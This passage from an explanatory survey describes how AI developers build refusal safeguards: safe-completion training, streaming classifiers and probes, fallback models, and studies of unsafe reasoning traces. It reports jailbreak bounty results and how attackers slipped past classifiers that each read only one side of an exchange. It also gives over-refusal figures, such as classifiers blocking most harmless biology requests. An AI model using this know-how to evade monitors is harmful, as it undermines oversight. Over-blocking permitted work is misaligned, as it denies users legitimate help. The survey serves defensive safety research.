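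GPT-6 Astra judged 89.0% of the dangerous instructions risky when asked, but refused only 56.8% when controlling the robot. In about half of the harmful runs across all twelve models, the model never mentioned the danger or the potential victim. These results give little support to the idea that harm becomes easier to recognise once a task is under way, but they don't test it very well, because the danger was visible from the start and many tasks took only a few movements.

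The safest time to take back a tool call is before the software runs it, when the call is still just text and there is nothing to undo. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each call against a set of rules while the model is still writing it. If the call breaks a rule, the software discards tokens back to the last acceptable point, such as the end of a valid argument, and the model continues from there. However, someone has to write the rules in advance, and an agent can follow all of them while carrying out a harmful plan.

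## The case for judging the answer instead of the request

A model trained with BSAFE can delete one bad sentence and keep the rest of its answer. This makes sense only if safety depends on what the model writes and not just on what the user asked. OpenAI based its safety training for GPT-5 on this idea in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should help as far as the safety policy allows, instead of having to choose between complying fully and refusing outright. They call the resulting answer a safe completion.

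In the main example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. One reads like an engineering exercise, while the other opens by asking how to light the charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second in one sentence. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the same work, notes that the person asking might be preparing a holiday display, doing a school project or building explosives. Since the information is the same and the second wording is hardly more sinister, at least one of o3's replies was probably a mistake.

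Refusal training makes this kind of flip likely. In a simplified version, the model gets a reward of 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. If a request has a 45% chance of being malicious, complying scores 0.55 on average and refusing scores 0.45, so the best policy is to comply completely. At 55%, it is to refuse completely. A few changed words can move the estimate that far, and the reward never favours an answer in between.

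People who write safety policies face the same choice. Many questions in biology and cybersecurity are dual-use, meaning the answers have both harmless and harmful uses. A rule against all virology questions would turn away students and researchers, but a looser rule would let some dangerous answers through. A general answer might serve most harmless users without giving much help to people who intend harm.

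### How safe-completion training works

The first stage closely follows deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on traces and answers that apply the safety policy. The difference is in the instructions for producing those examples. Deliberative alignment told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse, whereas the new instructions offer three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
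- general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't rule it out
- a refusal with a short reason and some useful alternatives, if the model can't safely help even in part

The larger change comes in reinforcement learning. Refusal training rewards a model for refusing when it should. In safe-completion training, two reward models read the request and the final answer. One gives a safety score s, which is 1 for an answer that fully follows the policy, 0 for a serious violation, and somewhere in between for a minor one. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward is the product:

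r = h · s

Some invented scores for a dual-use request show what this encourages.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One-line refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| The same, with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Full instructions get no reward, however useful they are, and a bare refusal gets very little. The last row shows a weakness. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being helpful while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but when the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small violation. How often this happens depends on how steeply the safety model lowers its score for borderline answers.

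OpenAI judges the answer during training. When a user sends a request, the model has to work out what a safe answer would leave out before it writes one, unless a separate classifier checks the text as it appears. A reasoning model can do this in its trace. In the part of GPT-5's fireworks trace that OpenAI published, the model notes that the user wants highly actionable instructions, decides to give no specific numbers, and plans to mention the standards for professional displays. With safe completion, the model therefore still decides during its reasoning, but it now decides what to include as well as whether to help.

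GPT-5 begins its answer to the fireworks prompt with "Sorry", declines to give the details, refers the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offers to draft a list of questions for suppliers. Under OpenAI's classification, this looks more like a refusal with alternatives than a partial answer. A licensed technician gets the same reply as someone building a bomb. This removes the need to guess who is asking, but harmless users don't get the details they needed.

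The method also takes intent into account. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour so that the main test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier. Under this policy, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

### What changed in OpenAI's tests

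Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. In the controlled pair, both models resembled o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and differed only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, products that differed in many other ways. A reasoning model graded each reply and classified each prompt's intent as benign, dual-use or malicious. It graded the helpfulness of only the safe replies, from 1 to 4.

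| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 | Helpfulness, controlled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | 9 percentage points higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | Similar | 10 percentage points higher | More than 1 point higher |

GPT-5 Thinking was also more helpful than o3 for all three types of intent. The controlled pair is better evidence for the method. In that comparison, the safety gain is mostly on dual-use prompts, as the argument implies it should be.

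The increase in helpfulness on malicious prompts has a lot to do with the scale, on which an outright refusal gets 1, a reply that teaches the user something about safety gets 2, and one that offers useful alternatives gets 3. A model could gain more than a point just by writing better refusals, without answering more of the question, though these refusals may still be worthwhile for the user.

However, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe on malicious requests for illicit help. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures are mostly minor. That would fit the reward, since a model that has to say something useful has more chances to say something wrong than one that stops after a single sentence.

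The researchers had a model rate each unsafe reply by the severity and likelihood of the harm, without showing it OpenAI's policy. Unsafe replies from the safe-completion models were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were rated moderate or high in harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies on these prompts, so its serious failures fell in number as well as in share. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on the same prompts, but the one trained with safe completion scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

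OpenAI also asked people to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which reply. They didn't see OpenAI's policy either, which makes their judgments a useful check on the automated grades.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
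| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, the model with safe-completion training gave a third fewer replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, and GPT-5 Thinking gave half as many as o3. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together. But safety rose by only three percentage points in the controlled pair. OpenAI seems to have found a way to make models much more helpful without making them less safe, rather than a way to make them much safer.

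Other researchers have taken up parts of the idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that aims for safe, informative replies instead of bare refusals. Its own method is more conservative because the model still refuses the same requests, but changes to its activations make the refusals explain more and offer alternatives.

### OpenAI's approach in late 2026

OpenAI now reports much of its safety testing under the heading "Safe Completions", including in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the October updates for its smaller GPT-6 models. The main figure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's reply or actions don't violate the policy. A one-line refusal counts as a success by this measure, so OpenAI compares the rate with helpfulness on legitimate requests. On prompts OpenAI chose for their difficulty, GPT-6 Astra did better on the two measures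 together than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

The system card also covers agents, whose actions may matter more than their final reply. An agent could make a fraudulent payment and then write a harmless summary. OpenAI therefore evaluated both actions and replies in its agentic tests, and found that GPT-6 Astra was better at avoiding harmful actions.

OpenAI has also given the model more information about who is asking. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and its safety context system collects warning signs across a user's conversations. This is a reasonable response to the fireworks problem. If every user gets the same answer, that answer has to be safe for the worst of them. Knowing something about the user lets the provider be strict with a few people and more generous with the rest. But a harmless user who is flagged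 by mistake gets the stricter treatment on every dual-use question.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the five values in the new version is minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

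The emphasis on consequences fits safe completion well, but the update keeps important parts of the earlier version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged. Harmful instructions from users and developers also remain on the list of risks, so a model that follows the document still has to consider the request as well as its own answer.

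Some requests have no useful part that a model could safely answer, and OpenAI still needs its models to refuse these outright. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biological risk organisation SecureBio, describes a failure to do so. SecureBio tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off. On a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening, it rarely refused, unlike earlier models in the same condition. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the other safeguards would have blocked these requests anyway.

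### When a safe answer follows an unsafe trace

The main objection to safe completion is that its two reward models score only the final answer, not the reasoning trace. If a model works out a dangerous procedure in its trace and then leaves it out of the answer, it gets the same reward as a model that never worked it out. The example traces in the first stage of training may discourage this, but the reward does not. Yuan and colleagues also graded only the answers, so their results don't measure how often GPT-5 does this.

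Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the open models DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70B. DeepSeek made R1-70B by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs. The researchers judged the reasoning traces and the answers separately, using the same instructions for both. AIR-Bench covers breaches of laws and company policies, the next two tests cover cyberattacks and the misuse of code, and WildGuard consists of jailbreak prompts.

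| Test | R1-70B, safe answers | R1-70B, safe traces | R1, safe answers | R1, safe traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 46.0% | 40.4% | 51.6% | 48.5% |
| Cyberattacks | 22.3% | 20.2% | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Misuse of code | 43.2% | 35.0% | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| WildGuard | 28.7% | 15.3% | 33.2% | 18.9% |

The traces were less safe than the answers in all eight comparisons. The gap also gives a minimum for how often a safe answer followed an unsafe trace:

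P(safe answer, unsafe trace) ≥ P(safe answer) − P(safe trace)

For R1 on WildGuard this is 33.2 − 18.9 = 14.3% of all replies, or about 43% of the safe answers. On AIR-Bench it is only 3.1% of all replies. (The WildGuard figure may be too high, because the harmful compliance rate that Zhou, Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for R1 on this test implies that only about 26% of its answers were safe.)

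Even so, the answers were the bigger problem for these models. R1 gave a safe answer to fewer than one in ten of the cyberattack prompts, and hiding the trace would do little to make the other answers safe. The objection matters more for a model whose answers are nearly always safe, because most of the harmful detail may then be in its trace.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues found two patterns behind the mismatches. In the more serious one, the trace works through the harmful request and flags the problem near the end, and the model then refuses. One trace went through ways to break into an organisation's computer network before the model declined in a single sentence. In the other pattern, the trace flags the problem early and then plans a safer answer. When asked how to reword articles to get past plagiarism checkers, R1 planned advice on honest paraphrasing. The judge can count general remarks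 in such a trace as unsafe, even though they would be little help to someone trying to cheat. The figures therefore mix traces that could do real damage with others that are mostly harmless.

This question depends on whether the trace contains any harmful text, so the deceptive safety alignment rate described earlier can't answer it. A trace with a complete set of harmful instructions followed by a refusal would count as safe under that rate.

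Leaks of personal data are easier to count, because a protected record either appears in the text or doesn't. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested open models that were meant to keep such records confidential. Depending on the model, protected information appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies. Olmo 3.1 32B Think exposed records in half of its replies, but rarely in the answer itself. The rates were lower for the two Gemma 4 models, at 16% for the 12-billion-parameter version and 3% for the larger one. Protecting privacy is a different task from refusing dangerous requests, but a test that checked only Olmo's answers would have missed nearly all of its leaks.

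### Who can read the trace

Reasoning made Qwen3-8B leak protected information less often to readers who see only its answers, but more often to readers who also see its reasoning traces. With reasoning off, 55% of its answers leaked. With reasoning on, 42% did, but the figure was 65% when the traces were counted as well.

Hiding the trace is the simplest response. *ReasoningShield* (2025) observed that almost all reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5, showed users their full traces. Anthropic and OpenAI now withhold raw traces, while DeepSeek still returns them. When the trace is hidden, ordinary users can't see any harmful detail in it. This makes OpenAI's decision to score only the answer easier to defend, especially since grading the trace could teach the model to hide its intentions there. OpenAI's monitors can still read GPT-6 Astra's traces, where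 a harmful passage may be a useful warning.

Hiding traces has drawbacks, however. Outside researchers can't repeat Zhou, Liu and colleagues' comparison on a model whose traces they can't see, so they have to take the developer's word for what is in them. Hidden traces also may not stay hidden, as the title of *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) suggests. If users can sometimes recover a trace, a provider has a reason to care about its contents even when nobody is meant to read it.

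If the provider shows a summary of the reasoning instead, the model that writes it can leave out dangerous details, but the summary needs as much care as an answer. A summary that lists the main steps of a harmful plan gives the user much of what makes the plan useful. Safe-completion training doesn't cover the summary unless the developer also trains or checks the model that writes it.

A provider that wants to show the full trace can filter it instead, though this is harder than filtering answers. *ReasoningShield* found that existing moderation tools struggled to detect risks in traces, where the harmful part may be a single step in a long chain of thought, and introduced a classifier for traces. A filter must also handle the first of the two patterns above, in which the refusal comes last. Unless the software holds the trace back until it is complete, the user will have read the harmful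 part before the refusal appears.

Other methods try to stop the harmful text from appearing. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) lists several for private or copyrighted material, including redaction, fine-tuning on cleaned-up traces, and steering, which adjusts a model's activations as it writes. Asking the model to leave it out doesn't seem to work. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* added an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning, and hidden leaks didn't fall significantly for any model.

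*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) trains the reasoning trace itself. In one of its examples, a model without this training advises against physically confronting a neighbour, but in its trace it has already considered where there would be fewer witnesses. The paper also compares its method with the earlier SafeChain on the same harmful request. Both models recognise the harm, but the SafeChain model goes on to discuss strategies that a reader might use, while the newly trained one turns to refusal and harmless alternatives. These are single examples chosen to illustrate the method, so they show its aim better than its reliability.

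Whoever runs an open-weight model can see its whole trace, so the developer can't hide, summarise or filter it. A developer who wants to use safe completion with such a model would have to make the trace safe as well as the answer, and accept that the trace may then be less informative about what the model is really doing.

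## Separate classifiers that stop an answer while it is being written

Resets and safe completion both leave the final decision to the model that writes the answer. A provider can instead leave it to a streaming classifier, which scores the answer itself, not just the request, and can cut it off partway through. If a user talks the model into helping with something dangerous, the classifier can still stop the answer because it has one narrow task and takes no part in the conversation. OpenAI's production safeguards would have done this for the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested.

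As with an input classifier, the provider can change a streaming classifier without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a change. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions, because it feared that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were passed from Fable 5 to a weaker model.

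These classifiers add computation to every answer and stop some harmless answers by mistake. Anthropic has published two generations of its system, and most of the work on the second went into reducing these two problems.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers using a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that define permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Including permitted categories is meant to limit over-refusal. The researchers had a model trained only to be helpful write requests and answers covering all the categories. They then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples for variety, and fine-tuned language models on them to serve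 as the classifiers.

Two classifiers guarded the model. One read the request, and the other read only the answer. At every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the software stopped the answer once this estimate passed a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They spent over 3,000 hours looking for one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give. A fault in the surrounding software made one reported attack seem to succeed, because it let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

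The prototype refused far too often for general use. A cheaper version, focused on chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested a different system, so these results don't show that the cheaper version would have resisted human attackers as well.

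Later testing showed that attackers could get past the classifiers by making each side of the exchange look harmless by itself, because each classifier read only one side.

### Reading the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It scores the request alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time together with the request. An answer full of odd substitutions may mean nothing by itself but be plainly harmful when read with the request.

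The researchers again paid people to attack the system, this time with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them, each meeting at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the new one. But the exchange classifier required 50% more computation because it used a larger model to read the answers.

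To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front, which checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there only leads to a second check. With a small language model as the first stage, about 10% of traffic went on to the second, and the cost fell to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's, though much of that reduction came from newer models and faster software. The first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining cost because it ran on everything.

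The final system therefore uses a linear probe as its first stage, similar in form to the refusal probe described earlier. The probe uses activations that the guarded model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

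The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. In a month of production traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges passed its threshold and went to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The probe's score still counts after that, in a weighted combination:

z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Here z is the raw score before σ turns it into a probability, so a score of zero corresponds to 50%. Suppose the system refuses whenever the final score is above zero, and the probe gives a score of 2, or 88%. The exchange would get through only if the classifier scored it below about −2.4, or 8%, so a classifier score of −1 would still lead to a refusal.

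The probe takes little compute, but it gets slightly more weight than a full language model because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than another language model's did, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weights for each combination using the same attacks they tested it on, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

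Using the probe gives up some of the independence that made a separate system attractive. The probe depends on how the guarded model represents the conversation, so a new model needs a newly trained probe. The second-stage classifier does not depend on those representations.

### Teaching a probe to judge an unfinished answer

A probe that scores each token separately will sometimes produce a high score for no good reason, and in a streaming system one false alarm ends the answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

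z̄(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the answer continues. A harmful passage produces high scores for many tokens in a row, which soon raises the average. In production, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running value. The software then has to store only one number.

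The training labels cause a harder problem. The probe has to judge the answer at every token, but each training example has just one label, which covers the whole exchange. Consider two answers to the same chemistry question that share a harmless opening of 100 tokens. Answer A then gives dangerous instructions, so its label is "harmful". Answer B stays harmless. Since the question and the opening are identical, the probe must give the same probability of harm, p, at each shared token in both answers. Ordinary training applies the final label at every token, so the combined loss at each shared token is

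−ln p − ln(1 − p)

This loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.39. A probe that correctly treats the opening as harmless and gives p = 0.02 has a loss of 3.93, nearly all of it from answer A. Training therefore penalises the correct early verdict and pushes the probe towards 50% on text that contains nothing harmful. That 50% is a reasonable forecast of how the answer will end, but a poor basis for deciding whether to stop the answer now.

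Sharma and colleagues' basic training loss has this problem because it compares the score at every token with the label for the complete answer. They also describe a version that uses the highest score so far, which fits streaming better because the software can't take back a decision to stop. But with this version, the model learns from only one token at a time.

The newer method keeps all the tokens but weights them by how harmful the probe considers them:

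L = Σ w(t) · loss(t), where w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all scored tokens s, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are. When τ is very small, only the most suspicious tokens count, and when it is very large, all scored tokens count equally. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

Suppose the probe's smoothed score is −4 throughout the 100-token opening of answer A and 3 throughout the next 100 tokens, which are harmful. Each harmful token then gets about 1,100 times as much weight as a token in the opening. The weighted loss is about 0.05, whereas a plain average over the tokens would be about 2.03. Scoring the opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the weighted loss, as long as the probe gives the harmful tokens high scores.

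The weighting penalizes false alarms much more heavily. Suppose answer B is also 200 tokens long and scores −4 everywhere except at one token, where it scores 3. A plain average would give a loss of about 0.03. With the weights, that token gets 85% of the total and the loss rises to about 2.6. This matches how the system works in use, where a single flag would cut off a harmless answer.

On the recorded attacks, a probe trained with both smoothing and weighting let through the fewest harmful answers, and one trained with neither let through the most. The probe also worked better when it read all of the model's layers, reaching a harmful compliance rate of about 1.4%. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

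The 1.4% rate is probably too low, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may have this effect. They judged the harmfulness of the complete answer but counted an attack as stopped if a flag came at any point. An attack flagged only at the last token therefore counts as stopped, even though the user may have read nearly the whole answer by then.

### What the final system achieved

The following table shows how much computation each system uses relative to the older two-classifier design, and the share of production queries it would refuse.

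| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. If the older design still added about 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

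Cunningham and colleagues measured the new system's refusals in a "shadow deployment", in which it scored real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Out of 100,000 queries, it would have sent about 5,500 to the second stage and refused about 50, or 0.05%. When the researchers rebuilt the older design with newer thresholds and measured it again, it refused 0.073%, so the new system cut refusals by about a third. This is a fairer comparison than the one they make with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025, which implies a cut of about seven eighths. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The refusal rate includes justified refusals as well as mistakes.

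The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. People spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system. The only serious weakness took 30 hours to find, and no attack got all eight questions answered in half the detail an unguarded model gives. But one weakness in 198,000 attempts is very little to estimate a rate from. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would be expected to find 3.7 serious weaknesses, and if the attempts were independent, they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

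Paid volunteers aren't the strongest possible attackers. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal method against the version with two language models, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

All of these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the refusal rate is for one classifier on one model. Anthropic chose much broader biology classifiers for the launch of Fable 5, so its users would have seen refusals far more often than one time in 2,000.

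### How Google and OpenAI arrange their classifiers

Google has a similar combination of a probe and a language model, but its published tests cover requests, not answers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

Google's design relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't refuse one. In Google's tests, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, and used the language model for about 8% of requests. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

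Google's main difficulty was detecting attacks in long prompts. One kind of probe, trained on short prompts, missed 87.9% of attacks hidden in very long ones. A version that averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average missed only 3.0%. This resembles Anthropic's smoothing and works for a related reason, because a short harmful passage that would be lost in an average over a million tokens stands out in a ten-token window. The windowed version still missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as harmless-looking stories, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't do much against attackers who adapt. They leave open whether a probe could flag an answer partway through.

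OpenAI also uses two tiers. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines only the conversations that do. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs that someone is trying to get harmful help. Filtering by subject is easier, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as those about biology homework, to the second tier.

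OpenAI has since added classifiers that work more like Anthropic's. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers read the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models on sensitive topics and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Other systems look across several conversations for suspicious patterns that no check on a single answer could find. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for the largest model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It admits that they also hinder some harmless users, and it lets those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

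### What happens after a refusal in mid-answer

When a classifier stops a Claude model partway through an answer, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat the partial output as incomplete and discard it. The user may already have read it. Anthropic also warns that refusals will continue unless the developer removes or rephrases the message that led to the refusal, or clears the conversation.

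What the refusal costs depends on when it arrives and, if it comes before any output, on the subject:

| When the refusal arrives | Reason | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | Cybersecurity, general harms or no named category | None |
| Before any output | Biology, building competing AI models or extracting the model's reasoning | The normal rate |
| Partway through the answer | Any | Input and the output already sent, at the normal rate |

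Anthropic has changed these rules twice in 2026. On 2 June, it announced that refusals before any output would be free on its own service (*Claude Platform*, 2026). On 24 September, it brought back charges for the three categories in the second row (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Anthropic says it wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose the categories where it sees few false alarms. Biology was added about seven weeks after a retrained classifier made false alarms there much rarer. Developers still pay nothing if the classifier blocks a harmless cybersecurity question before any output, but if it blocks the question partway through the answer, they pay for text that the documentation says to throw away.

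After many refusals, another model can take over the conversation. Developers can name up to three replacements or, since July, let Anthropic choose one based on the reason for the refusal. Some refusals have no recommended replacement, including those for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. If a replacement takes over mid-answer while the software is streaming the text, the text already sent stays in place and the second model continues from it. Otherwise, the system discards the partial answer and the second model starts again.

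Having the replacement model start afresh looks safer than having it continue the partial answer, because Qi and colleagues found that models are much worse at refusing once a harmful answer is under way. The replacement is usually less capable and may have its own classifiers, which reduces the risk of continuing. Developers can choose to continue the answer even when they retry by hand. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud, lets the second model either regenerate the answer or continue it. It also gives the developer a credit, valid for five minutes, to avoid paying a second time to store the earlier conversation.

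A replacement model makes false alarms less harmful, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. This helps Anthropic keep a deliberate safety margin around dangerous biology by having its classifier block requests that are very probably harmless. The arrangement works much better for someone asking about a blood test than for a professional researcher. Even after the August update, questions to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

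A false alarm can also affect later answers. After a replacement model takes over, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to it for about an hour, if those requests allow fallback. This avoids paying for a refusal on every turn, but a user whose harmless question set off the classifier may spend the rest of the conversation with the weaker model.

The switch can be hard to notice, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this complicated independent tests of Fable 5. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a separate log recorded the change of model, but the answer didn't show it. Evaluators who wanted to measure Fable 5 alone had to search the logs and exclude the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered. Those who used Anthropic's API got a refusal instead, and had to choose between counting it as a failure and sending the task to Opus 4.8.

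## When the decision is made in models studied so far

A streaming classifier can stop an answer no matter when the guarded model decided whether to refuse. The arguments for refusing before or during the reasoning trace depend much more on when models make that decision.

Three studies have tried to locate the decision, and at first sight they found it in different places.

| Study | Models | Evidence | Where the decision seems to fall |
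|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Four | Repeated sampling of traces and answers | In the first sentences of the trace, or gradually along it |
| Yin and colleagues | Ten | A probe run along the trace | At the last tokens of the trace |
| *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* | Four, plus five in a further check | A probe at the first token of the trace, and repeated answers from partial traces | At the end of the prompt |

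All three studies include the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which helps in comparing them.

### Comparing traces written for the same prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues (July 2025, later revised) reasoned that if a model decides before its trace begins, the trace it then writes shouldn't affect whether it refuses. They had each of four open-weight models write five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers per prompt. Their main set has 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. Because some models, particularly gpt-oss-20b, refused so many of these, the researchers added 500 more borderline prompts for this comparison.

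A judge who did not see the trace scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The researchers then used the standard deviation to measure how widely the scores spread around their average. They compared the spread across all answers to a prompt with the spread among answers that follow the same trace, averaged over the prompt's traces.

Suppose a prompt has two traces, and the model always refuses after one and always complies after the other. Half of the scores are 0 and half are 1, so the overall standard deviation is 0.5. Within each trace, every score is the same, so the standard deviation is zero, and knowing the trace is enough to predict whether the model refuses. If the model instead refused at random half the time after each trace, the standard deviation within a trace would be about the same as overall, and knowing the trace would not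 help predict whether it refuses.

| Model | Average score | Spread with the prompt fixed | Spread with the prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Qwen-7B, distilled from R1 | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the trace fixed roughly halved the spread in the two models distilled from R1, cut it by 38% in Qwen3-8B and nearly eliminated it in gpt-oss-20b. The same model wrote all five traces from the same prompt, so the traces differed only by chance. If the answers differ consistently from trace to trace, the text of the trace must be the cause.

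These averages exaggerate the effect, though. Suppose a model gives five answers from each of five reasoning traces, and refuses in 24 of the 25 answers. The standard deviation across all the answers is about 0.20. Within traces, it is 0.4 for the trace with the one compliant answer and zero for the other four, so the average is 0.08. That is a drop of almost 60%, and it would appear even if the trace had no influence on the compliant answer.

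On most prompts, gpt-oss-20b reaches the same outcome whichever reasoning trace it writes. This could mean that it decided before the trace, but as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could also reason its way to the same decision every time.

### How early the trace settles the outcome

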